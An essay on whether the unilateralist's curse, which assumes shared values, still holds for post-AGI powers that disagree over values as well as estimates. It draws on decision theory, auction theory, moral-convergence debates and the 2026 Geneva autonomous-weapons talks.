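# Disagreement over values and disagreement over estimates among post-AGI powers

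## The unilateralist's curse and its assumption of shared values

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one of its members can act alone. Each member judges whether a step would do good, their judgments vary, and the most optimistic member goes ahead regardless of what the others think. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, set out the standard model of the effect and several ways to counter it. They assume that the members all want the same thing and differ only in their estimates of what the step would bring about. Great powers often differ in their values too, so they would rank the outcomes differently even if they agreed on every fact. It is unclear how much of the analysis applies to them.

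The question becomes pressing if the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that humans do, leaves a handful of powers each able to change the world without the others' consent. These powers might be states, companies, coalitions or AI systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once humanity has reduced the risk of its own ruin to an acceptable level, it should work out what is worth wanting before it starts irreversible projects. This period is called the long reflection, and the proposed lengths listed in the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Long reflection* range from centuries to millions of years. Every power would have to hold back for all that time. If each of them could take one contested and irreversible step (the initiative), such as sending out self-replicating probes that would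 claim distant star systems and could not be recalled, any single power could end the reflection by taking it.

### The model

Bostrom and colleagues start from the winner's curse, a known problem with auctions. When many bidders estimate the worth of the same good, the bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is probably too high, so the winner overpays. The agents in their model differ from bidders, who want the good for themselves, in that they want to act only if acting serves everyone.

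Let there be N powers, and let V be the true value of the initiative, positive if it makes the world better and negative if it makes the world worse. No power knows V. Power i estimates it as V + e_i, where the error e_i is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other powers' errors. The errors have standard deviation σ. Each power follows the naive rule of acting if its estimate is above zero and holding back otherwise.

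Suppose that V is in fact negative. A power then holds back as long as its error is no larger than −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is at most x; the chance that one given power holds back is F(−V). Since the errors are independent, the chance that all N hold back is F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V)^N. What remains is the chance that at least one power wrongly acts:

1 − F(−V)^N

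If V = −1 and errors are normally distributed with σ = 1, the initiative's harm equals one standard deviation of error. Each power correctly refrains with probability F(1), about 0.841, so a lone power errs 16% of the time. The chance of wrongful action is 49.9% with four powers (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four) and 57.8% with five. The same formula gives the other figures below, including those for an initiative twice as bad.

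| Number of powers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V = −1 | 16% | 29% | 50% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| V = −2 | 2% | 4% | 9% | 11% | 21% | 37% |

No individual power is biased in this model, since each one's errors average zero. But the largest error determines whether anyone acts, and the largest of five such errors averages about 1.16, and the largest of twenty about 1.87. As N grows, the chance of wrongful action approaches certainty, unless errors are bounded and the initiative is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

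Good initiatives are rarely lost when any one power can act alone. If V = +1 and five powers could act, the world loses the benefit only if all five are too pessimistic to act, which happens about once in ten thousand cases. Good proposals are often blocked, however, when a step needs everyone's cooperation and any member can veto it. The most pessimistic member then decides the outcome, and a group of five will block a good proposal (V = +1) 58% of the time.

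### Three families of correction

As a remedy Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. An agent who is acting out of concern for the common good, in a situation where any member could act or block alone, should lower its likelihood of doing so to the level at which the group as a whole could expect to be free of the curse. They describe three ways to comply:

- Deliberation: the agents share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, in the hope that their estimates converge.
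- Rational self-correction: each agent, without necessarily talking to the others, asks what the initiative would be worth if its own estimate were the highest of all, and so demands a stronger case before it acts.
- Deference: each agent keeps its own opinion but leaves the decision to a vote, an existing law or some designated member, on the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought".

Self-correction draws on two terms from probability theory. An agent's prior is the probability it gives to a claim before it takes in a piece of evidence, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which several scientists could each publish a risky paper. They share a prior of 50% that publication would be good, and each has a private impression that is right with probability p. Suppose there are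 five scientists and p is 75%. A scientist with a favourable impression then has a posterior of 75%, and a naive one publishes.

A more careful scientist notices that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they follow their impressions, their silence means that all four impressions were unfavourable. Her favourable impression cancels one of these, and each of the remaining three divides the odds by three. The odds fall from even to 1 to 27, a posterior probability of about 4%. For n scientists the formula is 1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^(n−2)), which is always below one half when there are three or more. Rational scientists would therefore not all follow the rule "publish if it looks good to me". Universal silence isn't stable either. If everyone stays silent whatever their impression, the silence carries no information, and a scientist with a favourable impression is back at 75%.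 In one stable outcome, a scientist with a favourable impression publishes only some of the time, about 15% in a group of fifteen.

The result shows that the curse affects altruists who act on their own impression and ignore what the others' inaction implies, rather than all groups of altruists, as is commonly thought. Bostrom and colleagues knew this but doubted that real agents could do the calculation. They had similar doubts about relying on Robert Aumann's theorem, by which rational agents with the same prior cannot knowingly disagree. More capable AI systems might be able to do the calculation, but the scientists' reasoning also requires that the four silent colleagues want what the fifth wants. If they stay silent because they dislike the outcome that she would welcome, their silence is not evidence that she has misjudged it.

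### Where shared values enter

The assumption of shared values is visible in the notation. V has no subscript, so the initiative has the same value for every power, and the powers can disagree only in their estimates of it. Bostrom and colleagues define V as the initiative's contribution to the common good and stipulate that it does not depend on who takes the step. The first feature of the curse they list is that it does not arise from self-interest.

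Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas spell this out in the notes to an earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). In one note, they say that the common good depends partly on the wellbeing of all morally significant individuals, but leave open whether it also depends on the distribution of wellbeing or on things of value in themselves. They do assume that every agent pursues a single common good, and in another note, on game theory, they assume that "all agents share a single utility function".

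A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent likes better, and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The function formally represents the agent's values, as the prior and posterior represent its beliefs. The game-theoretic note relies on a short proof by Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. For each possible state of the world, Armstrong defines two utilities, one if nobody acts and one if at least one agent does. V is the second minus the first. He assumes that both utilities are the same for every agent, that the agents cannot communicate, and that they all adopt whichever common strategy gives the highest expected utility.

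Armstrong shows that this strategy is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can do better by departing from it alone. When one of n identical agents makes a small change of strategy, the effect is one nth of what it would be if all of them made the same change. The joint change cannot help, because the common strategy was already the best, so the single change cannot help either. The correction therefore needs no enforcement. But this argument works only because the group and the agent score outcomes with the same function. A power with its own utility function may gain by abandoning a strategy that is best for the group, in which case someone has to enforce the correction.

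In a further note to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues briefly consider self-interested agents. They observe that such an agent can make the wrong decision for the common good because its interest may differ from the common good, or because it may overestimate how much the initiative would benefit it. Let w_i, the value offset, be what power i adds to or subtracts from V because of its own values, and let τ be the spread of these offsets among the powers. The initiative is worth V + w_i to power i, but power i estimates its worth as V + w_i + e_i. The first reason in the note concerns w_i and the second concerns e_i. In the standard model every w_i is zero. If V = −1 and some power has an offset of +3, that power will act even with perfect information, and it will be right to do so by its own values.

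An offset need not be selfish. One power might believe that a galaxy full of happy minds is worth almost any risk, while another holds that nobody has the right to decide the future for everyone else. Both could sincerely claim to serve the common good. Bostrom and colleagues say that adherents of many moral theories could accept their norms, since those theories agree that there is reason to take an initiative if and only if it contributes to the common good. But two powers that understand "the common good" differently can both accept that statement and still want opposite things, even when they know all the facts.

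The principle of conformity applies only to agents "acting out of concern for the common good", so it does not cover a power with other concerns. The working paper includes an awkward borderline case, a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. The bosses are hardly serving the common good, but Bostrom and colleagues concede that they might believe they are, follow the principle, and so keep the cartel alive. A group can therefore be sincerely concerned for the common good and still have goals that outsiders do not share.

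Two of the examples in the published article could just as well be disputes over interests. In the first, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, one judges that it would do more good than harm, and the temperature falls by almost a degree. By the formula above, at least one of twenty well-meaning nations would release the aerosols 97% of the time if V were −1. But cooling might improve harvests in a hot country and reduce them in a cold one, so a hot country's government that cared mainly about its own harvests would release the aerosols even if its forecast were perfectly accurate. We can't tell from the example whether the nation that acted had such a government or one that had the science wrong.

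Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but doubted that geoengineering would go this way in practice. He expected long, tedious negotiations, as with pollution, until all the powerful actors accepted the result at least grudgingly and the few weaker objectors were overruled. He thought this would cure the curse because negotiators share information and estimates along the way. But grudging acceptance suggests that the parties settled for less than they wanted, rather than that they discovered they were wrong. His other examples of institutions that cope well with individual error, including courts, politics and markets, also consist largely of people with opposed aims.

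The second example is the veto in the United Nations Security Council, which Bostrom and colleagues present as a case of one member blocking alone. The Soviet Union used it to keep new members out of the United Nations, the United States to stop resolutions critical of Israel, and Russia and China to stop resolutions on Syria. Here they admit that some vetoes presumably reflect national interests, but suggest that others may reflect different estimates of the common good. Their evidence is that governments defend vetoes in those terms, as the United States did in 2011 when it argued that a resolution on Israeli settlements would impede peace talks. This is weak evidence, because a government that blocked the resolution for reasons of its own would also have had reason to offer that defence.

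*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay for people who campaign on behalf of possibly sentient AI systems, lists "Shared Goals" as the first condition of the curse. In its example, ten organisations that are each right 90% of the time about a risky campaign together avoid a mistaken launch only 35% of the time. If they scrutinise their own and one another's plans and cut the error rate to 3%, that figure rises to 74%. This scrutiny reduces e_i, the error in each organisation's estimate, but an organisation that wanted the campaign for its own sake could pass every check and still launch it. The essay accordingly treats the curse as a special case of a wider problem, in which one party burdens others without their consent. That problem can arise without shared goals, and the case for the curse's remedies then no longer reliably holds.

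*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the name to such a case. It models a winner-takes-all race to AGI between two players who would both be harmed by a catastrophe. A player that trusts its own safeguards more than its rival's becomes more willing to move first as the feared catastrophe gets worse, which the paper presents as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. The players disagree partly over estimates, since each may misjudge whose safeguards are better. But each also prefers its own victory to the other's, so the value of moving first depends on who does it, and they would still have a reason to compete even if they agreed on a correct estimate of the danger.

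## How to tell a difference in values from a difference in estimates

If two powers that disagree about an initiative shared all their evidence and reasoning, any disagreement due to different estimates would vanish, and any that remained would be due to different values. In the model, complete sharing would give every power the same error e_i, though not necessarily zero, because a group can pool everything it knows and still be wrong. The value offsets w_i would not change, so any disagreement they cause would remain.

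The definition needs a supplement, because two powers might start from different priors, be unable to give any reason for them, and keep making different forecasts after sharing everything. They still disagree about what will happen, so it would be odd to say that they differ in values. The test for such cases is to describe one possible set of consequences in full and ask each power whether it would want the initiative if it had exactly those consequences. If the powers agree for every such description, they differ only in their estimates.

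### Hard cases

One government can be more cautious than another even when both judge the dangers to be the same. Suppose two powers each hold 100 star systems and could stake them all on an even chance of 250 or none, and they agree on the odds. One values every system equally, so it expects 125 from the gamble and takes it. The other values each additional system less, so that its utility is the square root of the number it holds. Its utility is √100, or 10, if it keeps its systems, and the gamble's expected utility is half of √250, or about 7.9, so it declines. Since they agree on the odds, they differ in values. If both knew that the gamble would succeed, both would take it, so a difference in attitude to risk can go unnoticed where there is no uncertainty. A government may also be cautious because it suspects that everyone's forecasts leave something out. That suspicion is an estimate,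 and a good record of past forecasts ought to weaken it.

Impatience can also come from values, estimates or both. A power that discounts the future by 0.1% a year gives a benefit a thousand years away 37% of its present weight. At 1% a year, the weight falls below one twenty-thousandth, and a long reflection would look like a waste of time. If a power discounts at 1% because it simply cares less about later benefits, it has different values from a patient one. If it uses the same rate because it thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a catastrophe will destroy everything it hopes to enjoy, it has made an estimate, and evidence about the risk could change its mind.

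The two players in the race to AGI would each prefer to win even if they agreed on all the facts. Philosophers call such preferences indexical because what they refer to depends on who holds them, like the word "I". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of people who want to avoid starving much more than they want people in general to avoid it. Both players could describe their aim as "that I win", but they rank the outcomes in opposite orders, so they differ in values. Governments rarely state such a preference openly. They usually claim that the world would be safer in their hands than in a rival's, which is an estimate. One could ask such a government whether it would step aside if it learned that the rival would govern just as well, since a refusal would show that the estimate was not its whole reason.

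Disputes about what counts as welfare are the hardest to classify. Two powers might both want as much welfare as possible, but one might define it as pleasure and the other as the satisfaction of preferences. Facts about brains or computers would not settle that dispute. But some of a power's stated values can rest on a mistake. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, an essay on how people can be wrong about their own morality, describes a man called Bob whose views about fetuses could be mistaken in two ways. He may wrongly believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world, and correcting him would change what he wants as a means to his ends but not the ends themselves. Or he may have decided what makes someone a person while he was confused about consciousness, and a better understanding would change the ultimate ends he states. Powers that disagree about whether digital minds matter could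 be making either mistake. By the definition above, any part of a power's stated values that would change under full information and reasoning is an estimate, so a power's own account of its values is only a first guess at w_i.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the difference

Outsiders see only what a power does, which depends on the sum V + w_i + e_i. If V = −1 and a power acts, it may have a value offset (w_i) of +2 and no estimation error (e_i), or an error of +2 and no offset, since both give a total of +1.

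Even a long record of choices may not separate a difference in values from a difference in estimates. The statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer a person's probabilities from their bets. If a government would pay up to $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if a disaster happens, it presumably thinks the disaster is about 30% likely. But the inference assumes that $100 is worth the same to the government whether or not the disaster happens. Robert Aumann raised this difficulty in a letter to Savage in 1971. A man whose wife may die in an operation could prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss, even if he thinks the odds are equal, because money would mean little to him without her.

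Economists call each way the world might turn out a state, and they call utility state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs. Expected utility is the sum, over all possible states, of each state's probability times the utility of what happens in it. If an observer multiplies a state's probability by some positive number and divides the utilities in that state by the same number, the products stay the same, and choices depend only on the products. The new beliefs and values therefore explain every choice as well as the old ones did, as long as the probabilities still add up to one.

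Suppose power A thinks the initiative has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which A would count as a loss of 90. Power B puts the chance at 30% but would count the disaster as a loss of only 30. Each expects a modest gain if all goes well.

| | Power A | Power B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 30% |
| Loss in a disaster | 90 | 30 |
| Gain otherwise | 7 | 9 |
| Expected value | −2.7 | −2.7 |
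| Expected value if the chance were 20% | −12.4 | +1.2 |

Both powers hold back, and offers of compensation would not reveal how they differ either. A promise to cover a third of the loss would be worth 3 to each, since A sees a 10% chance of receiving 30 and B sees a 30% chance of receiving 10. But A thinks the loss is less likely and has much more to lose. Because they agree for different reasons, if they pooled their evidence and settled on a risk of 20%, B would want to go ahead and A would be more opposed than before.

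The last row of the table suggests that an observer could solve this problem by asking what each power would choose if the probabilities were given. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) formalizes this approach. It adds to the usual axioms of expected utility a requirement that a person's actual preferences be consistent with those the person would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. Because the probabilities are fixed by hypothesis, the person's answers reveal their utilities, which an observer can then use to infer their actual beliefs from their actual choices.

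The method has a technical weakness, since the observer has to choose the hypothetical probabilities. According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), that choice is arbitrary, so the theory does not guarantee a unique answer about what the person believes. A later version, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), uses different axioms that do guarantee one. In it, the decision-maker has a second set of preferences over lotteries whose prizes combine a state and an outcome, such as "there is a disaster and we are compensated". The two sets have to agree within any one state. But no one can actually offer a government a lottery over whether the climate collapses, so an observer has to ask the government what it would choose, and a government with something to hide can answer dishonestly.

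The economist Jacques Drèze looked instead at cases in which people can influence which state comes about. Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of disaster by five percentage points. The gap in value between the good and bad outcomes is 97 for power A and 39 for power B, so the measure is worth 5% of that gap to each, or 4.85 to A and 1.95 to B. What each would give up for the measure therefore shows how much it has at stake. This works only if both accept the figure of five points. If they believed instead that the measure would halve the risk, whatever the risk is, it would be worth 4.85 to A and 5.85 to B, and B would seem to have more at stake. Great powers in a quarrel are likely to disagree about the effect of a safety measure too.

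### Interests presented as worries about facts

Powers also have a motive to present a difference in values as a difference in estimates, as governments do when they defend a veto in the Security Council. A forecast of harm gives other powers a reason to change their minds, while an admitted interest mostly gives them a reason to ask for something in return. A power that presents its own offset w_i as a worry about V isn't necessarily lying, because officials easily come to believe forecasts that suit them.

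The Geneva talks of November 2026 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, show how hard it is to tell a difference in values from a difference in estimates. The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which make decisions by consensus, met to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate for treaty negotiations, although campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

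Officially the dispute is over whether international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, already covers autonomous weapons well enough. The United States, Russia and Israel hold that it does, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026), while the Red Cross holds that it does not sufficiently address their specific risks. Some of the American arguments are forecasts that one could check. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General in 2024, the United States warned that new bans could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective", because they would hold up precise "smart" weapons and leave armies using "dumb" ones that may endanger more civilians. In a 2026 working paper, the Russian Federation likewise argues that military AI improves accuracy and reduces human error, and that restrictions are premature while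 states still disagree on definitions. If these forecasts are the real reason for their opposition, the powers differ from the treaty's supporters in their estimates, and good data on civilian deaths should bring the two sides closer.

Both governments also give reasons that concern who gains. Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), list three arguments that recur in American statements at the talks, one of which is that fixed standards of human control could make American forces less effective against adversaries that face no such limits. Russia wants humanitarian concerns balanced against "legitimate defence interests", and complains that standards of "responsible" use would favour the countries that wrote them and hold back the rest. More accurate forecasts of civilian harm would not remove these concerns.

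Some details favour the second reading. The American submission describes draft articles, written with six allies, that would forbid designing autonomous weapons to target civilians or to cause civilian losses out of proportion to the military advantage. A binding treaty limited to those bans would not block a more precise weapon, so the humanitarian forecast alone cannot explain why Washington prefers voluntary rules. Washington may have other forecasts that explain it, for instance that negotiators would add broader bans or that rivals would sign and cheat.

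Russia's paper recommends that each state review its own new weapons, and notes that the relevant rule does not oblige a state to report the results. That would withhold the evidence that could settle a dispute over estimates. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night, when the draft no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by 3:30 a.m. It is hard to see how a forecast about civilian casualties could rule out negotiating at all, though a government that expected any negotiation to produce bad rules might act the same way.

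The treaty's supporters also rely on both estimates and values. Campaigners say that the weapons behave unpredictably and will make fatal errors, which is an estimate. But Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch says that machines should "never be allowed to decide who lives and dies", and that objection would presumably stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Whether existing law is "sufficient" is also partly a question of values, because the answer depends on how many civilian deaths one would accept for a given military advantage.

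### Are values themselves estimates?

A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them, can object to the distinction between values and estimates. If there is a fact about which outcomes are best, then a power's values are its estimate of that fact, and the offset w_i is a moral error. The original model then applies again, with V as the true moral worth of the initiative and w_i + e_i as the total error. If the two errors are independent and average zero, the total has a spread of √(σ² + τ²), and the curse becomes more severe. With V = −1, five powers and both spreads equal to 1, the chance that some power wrongly acts rises from 58% to 75%. On this view, the power whose values most favor the initiative has the same reason to defer to the others as the power with the most optimistic forecast.

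The objection works against anyone who treats moral conviction as beyond correction. A power that is certain that a galaxy of happy minds justifies almost any risk should be troubled when equally thoughtful powers disagree. But the objection requires both that there is a moral truth and that the powers want to follow it. Philosophers distinguish someone who wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be (the good *de dicto*), from someone who wants a particular thing and happens to think it best (*de re*). In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Alice may help the poor because she cares about them, and would continue even if she learned that something else was better, so her commitment does not function as an estimate of what is best. A power that wants victory for its own sake is even further from making such an estimate.

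The model also assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, which may well be false of moral errors. If every power's ethics leans towards giving that power more, the average of their views will not be close to the truth, and deferring to it will correct little.

Under the definition at the start, a moral disagreement is a difference in estimates only if shared evidence and reasoning would end it. So the objection amounts to a prediction that the powers' values would converge if they reflected long enough with good enough help. AI advisers could make that reflection possible after AGI.

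### Whether values would converge after AGI

The case for convergence starts from the observation that much moral disagreement today is about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. Others reason badly from principles they share, and would admit the mistake if someone showed it to them. Advanced AI should be good at clearing up both problems. It could also do far more reflection than humans have ever managed, because each person could have AI systems work through what they would think after millions of years of thought, from many starting points. The world also seems to have moved in one direction already on slavery, democracy and the position of women. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that many people he has met, including some who doubt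 that there are moral truths, think even a single ruler of the world would have a good chance of ending up with nearly the best possible future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept the premise about factual disagreement but doubt the conclusion. They think it unlikely, even in fairly good conditions, that most people with power would both reach the correct moral view and be moved to act on it. They argue that present agreement is weak evidence of future agreement, because health, wealth and autonomy are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values satisfied preferences both want people to be healthy. With enough technology, however, the first might aim for something like undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left in it, which the second would think close to worthless. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views have had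 little chance to diverge, much as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

They are just as cautious about moral progress. Some of it may be due to pressure. In 1890, after the American government had pushed hard to end polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Other progress came because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain.

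Powers also might not use AI advice to question their own aims. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Wealth might not make powers more altruistic either. Very rich people might soon satisfy their selfish wants and spend most of what remains on others, but Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires could draw about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without depleting them, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Some people may also want to collect galaxies, or to own more of them than a rival does, and such wants have no natural limit.

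Their more general argument considers moral realism and anti-realism separately. If realism is true, the correct ethics is probably far from what people now want and would strike most of them as alien. According to internalism, nobody can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it, so people who suspected that the truth would conflict with what they want would have a motive not to learn it. According to externalism, someone can hold a moral belief without being motivated to act on it, so powers might all learn the truth and carry on as before, much as many people agree that they ought to give more to charity but don't.

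This part of the argument depends on a guess about what the moral truth is, and a superintelligent adviser might be good at making a strange truth attractive. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon, and they compare the adviser's task to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. Their reply is most convincing for powers that have to decide soon, because a long reflection would allow more time to explain.

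If realism is false, people have no common target to converge on. Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly discuss one form of anti-realism, subjectivism, on which what is good depends on what a person wants, or would want after some idealised process of reflection. Ethics then has many "free parameters" that neither logic nor evidence fixes. Even if two people both became classical utilitarians and wanted only to maximise pleasure, they would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. The process of reflection also has free parameters, such as how much to trust first intuitions and how far one is willing to move from one's present outlook. People who start with different views have no reason to make all these choices the same way.

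An optimist could reply that wise agents, seeing that equally rational agents had different intuitions, would all defer to some average of everyone's views. They would then act alike even though their intuitions still differed. But deferring makes sense only for a power that treats intuitions as evidence of something beyond them, or that values agreement for its own sake. An anti-realist power doesn't treat intuitions as evidence of this kind, so it has reason to defer only if it values agreement.

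The argument about free parameters is strong, but it rules out only a demanding kind of convergence. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, so on their view even small moral differences could forfeit most of the value. Powers deciding whether to hold back have to agree only that the initiative is worse than waiting. Powers with quite different ideals could agree on that, much as people with different ideals agree that curing easily curable diseases should be an early priority. The agreement would be most fragile where the initiative itself forces a choice between ideals, such as sending out probes that would claim distant galaxies for one ideal and close them to the others. If the comparison with the walkers is right, the agreement could also weaken over time. During centuries of reflection, the powers would probably resolve many of their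 factual disputes, which would reduce σ, while their ideals moved further apart, which would increase τ.

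## What happens to the curse when the powers want different things

We can study the curse among powers that disagree about values as well as facts by adding a value offset w_i for each power i to the standard model. Power i then acts if V + w_i + e_i is above zero, where e_i is its error. If the offsets and errors are all independent and normally distributed with mean zero, w_i + e_i has variance σ² + τ², and for a given V the chance that someone acts depends only on that total variance.

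Take five powers, an initiative with V = −1 and a total variance of 1, and divide the variance in three different ways.

| | All error | All values | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of errors (σ²) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Variance of offsets (τ²) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that someone acts | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Chance with perfect evidence about V | 0% | 58% | 34% |

If all the variance comes from error, this is the original model, in which any power that acts has misjudged the initiative and perfect evidence would stop it. If all the variance comes from values, a power acts when its offset is above 1. That is the right choice by its own values, so evidence would not change its decision.

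In the mixed case, perfect evidence removes the errors and leaves the offsets, whose spread is √0.5, or about 0.71. A power then acts only if its offset is above 1, which has a probability of 7.9%, so the chance that at least one of five acts is 1 − 0.921^5, or about 34%. Without that evidence, about two thirds of the powers that act are making a mistake by their own standards and would hold back if they knew V. Evidence would also lead some powers to act, because about a third of those with offsets above 1 hold back only because their forecasts are too pessimistic.

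Evidence helps less in larger groups. With twenty powers and the same even split, it lowers the chance of action only from 97% to 81%, because at least one power probably has values that favour the initiative strongly enough to act. Diverging ideals can also cancel the benefit of evidence. If a long reflection removed every factual error but the spread of offsets grew from 0.71 to 1, the chance of action among five powers would return to 58%.

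An observer who saw 58 of a hundred such initiatives go ahead could not tell which of the three cases had produced them.

### What counts as too much action

In the original model, the meaning of "too much" is unambiguous. The initiative is worth V to every power, so if V is −1, it lowers total welfare and leaves every power worse off, and every power would veto it if they knew the facts. Once offsets differ, an initiative can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

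If one power has an offset of +3 and the other four have none, the initiative is worth +2 to the first power and −1 to each of the others, for a total of −2. If the first power's offset were +6, the total would be +1. The initiative would then raise total welfare, but the other four powers would still lose by it and would veto it if they could.

In the all-values case above, the choice of standard makes an enormous difference to how often the initiative ought to go ahead:

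| Standard | How often the initiative should go ahead |
|---|---|
| Each power may do as it likes | 58% |
| Act if the five powers gain in total | 1.3% |
| Act only if no power objects | 0.01% |

There is no excess action by the first standard, but nearly all of it is excessive by the second, since someone acts 58% of the time and the total of gains and losses is positive in just over 1% of cases. However, adding up gains and losses requires a common scale, and a power that wants the initiative has a motive to exaggerate its gains. The sum also leaves out everyone who holds no power, who may have the most to lose.

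The Pareto test avoids such comparisons, but it cannot alone show that there is too much action. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, each by its own standards. The initiative almost never meets this test, but neither does stopping it, because that leaves the power that wanted to act worse off. The test rules out the initiative only if restraint is the starting point and any departure from it needs everyone's consent, which gives each power a veto. An eager power will ask why restraint should have that privilege. Supporters of a long reflection can answer that waiting keeps other options open and the initiative closes them, but this will not persuade a power that puts little value on keeping them open.

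### The parallel in auctions

Bostrom and colleagues modelled the curse on the winner's curse, and auction theorists have long known that the winner's curse depends on what the bidders disagree about. Milgrom and Weber (1982) distinguish two standard models in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*. In the private-values model, each bidder knows exactly what the object is worth to him but not what it is worth to the others. This fits goods that people buy to consume, such as wine, because one person's enjoyment is no evidence of another's. In the common-value model, the object is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The usual example is oil drilling rights, whose value depends on how much oil is in the ground and what it will sell for.

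The winner's curse arises with common values, and some petroleum engineers blamed it for oil companies' low profits on offshore tracts in the 1960s. With purely private values, the highest bidder is the person who wants the object most. He isn't relying on an estimate that could prove too high, and he learns nothing from the others' dropping out about how much he will enjoy the object.

Most real auctions have both elements. A buyer may love a painting and also wonder whether it is genuine and what it would fetch later. Goeree and Offerman (1999), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, worked out how rational bidders behave in such cases. In their main example, firms bid for a licence to operate in a market. Each firm knows its own costs, which correspond to the offset w_i, and has a rough estimate of consumer demand, which is the same for all firms and corresponds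 to V. A firm with middling costs and an over-optimistic forecast can outbid a firm with lower costs and a realistic one. When demand is certain, the firm with the lowest costs always wins. As uncertainty about demand grows, that firm's chance of winning falls towards 1/n, the chance it would have if the licence were given at random to one of the n bidders.

People seem to handle this mixture fairly well when money is at stake. *Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values* (Offerman and Goeree, 2002) reports a series of such auctions run in the laboratory. Some bidders fell victim to the winner's curse, but they weighed the two kinds of information roughly as rational bidders would. This is mildly encouraging for the idea that powers could correct their errors while pursuing their own ends, though bidding is far simpler than judging a step with consequences for the whole world.

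The parallel with auctions fails in one important respect, because when the power that most wants an initiative takes it, all the others have to live with the result. In an auction, the losing bidders keep their money and are no worse off than before. A private-values auction is therefore efficient, and better information about the common value makes a mixed auction more efficient by helping the bidder with the highest private value to win. Among the powers, better information stops those that would have acted by mistake and leaves the ones whose values are furthest from the rest. With purely private values, there is no mistake and so no winner's curse, but an initiative can still do harm.

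### Caution as a correction

Rational bidders protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding less than their estimates. A power can likewise assume that all the others have held back, which makes its own choice decisive, and so demand a stronger case before it acts.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when agents share the same values. They assume that V is normally distributed across initiatives, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and that the error in each agent's estimate also has a variance of 1. An agent on its own should act whenever its estimate is above zero. If two agents could act, each should do so only if its estimate is above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1.

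Suppose four powers adopt the threshold of 1 and the initiative has a true value of −1. A power then acts wrongly only if its error is greater than 2. The chance that at least one of the four does so is about 9%, compared with 50% if they all act on any favourable estimate. But the threshold also makes them miss more good initiatives. If the true value is +1, all four hold back about 6% of the time, which would almost never happen if they acted on any favourable estimate.

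To find this threshold, an agent has to know how V and the errors vary, that the errors are independent, and that the others are following the same strategy. Powers with different values also need to know something about the distribution of the offsets. Armstrong's proof that nobody gains by departing from the best common strategy no longer applies to them.

In *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, each scientist has only a favourable or an unfavourable impression, so they can't gradually raise their threshold for publishing. Instead, scientists with a favourable impression publish only some of the time. The probability that they publish must make them indifferent between publishing and staying silent, given what the others' silence would imply if everyone followed the same rule.

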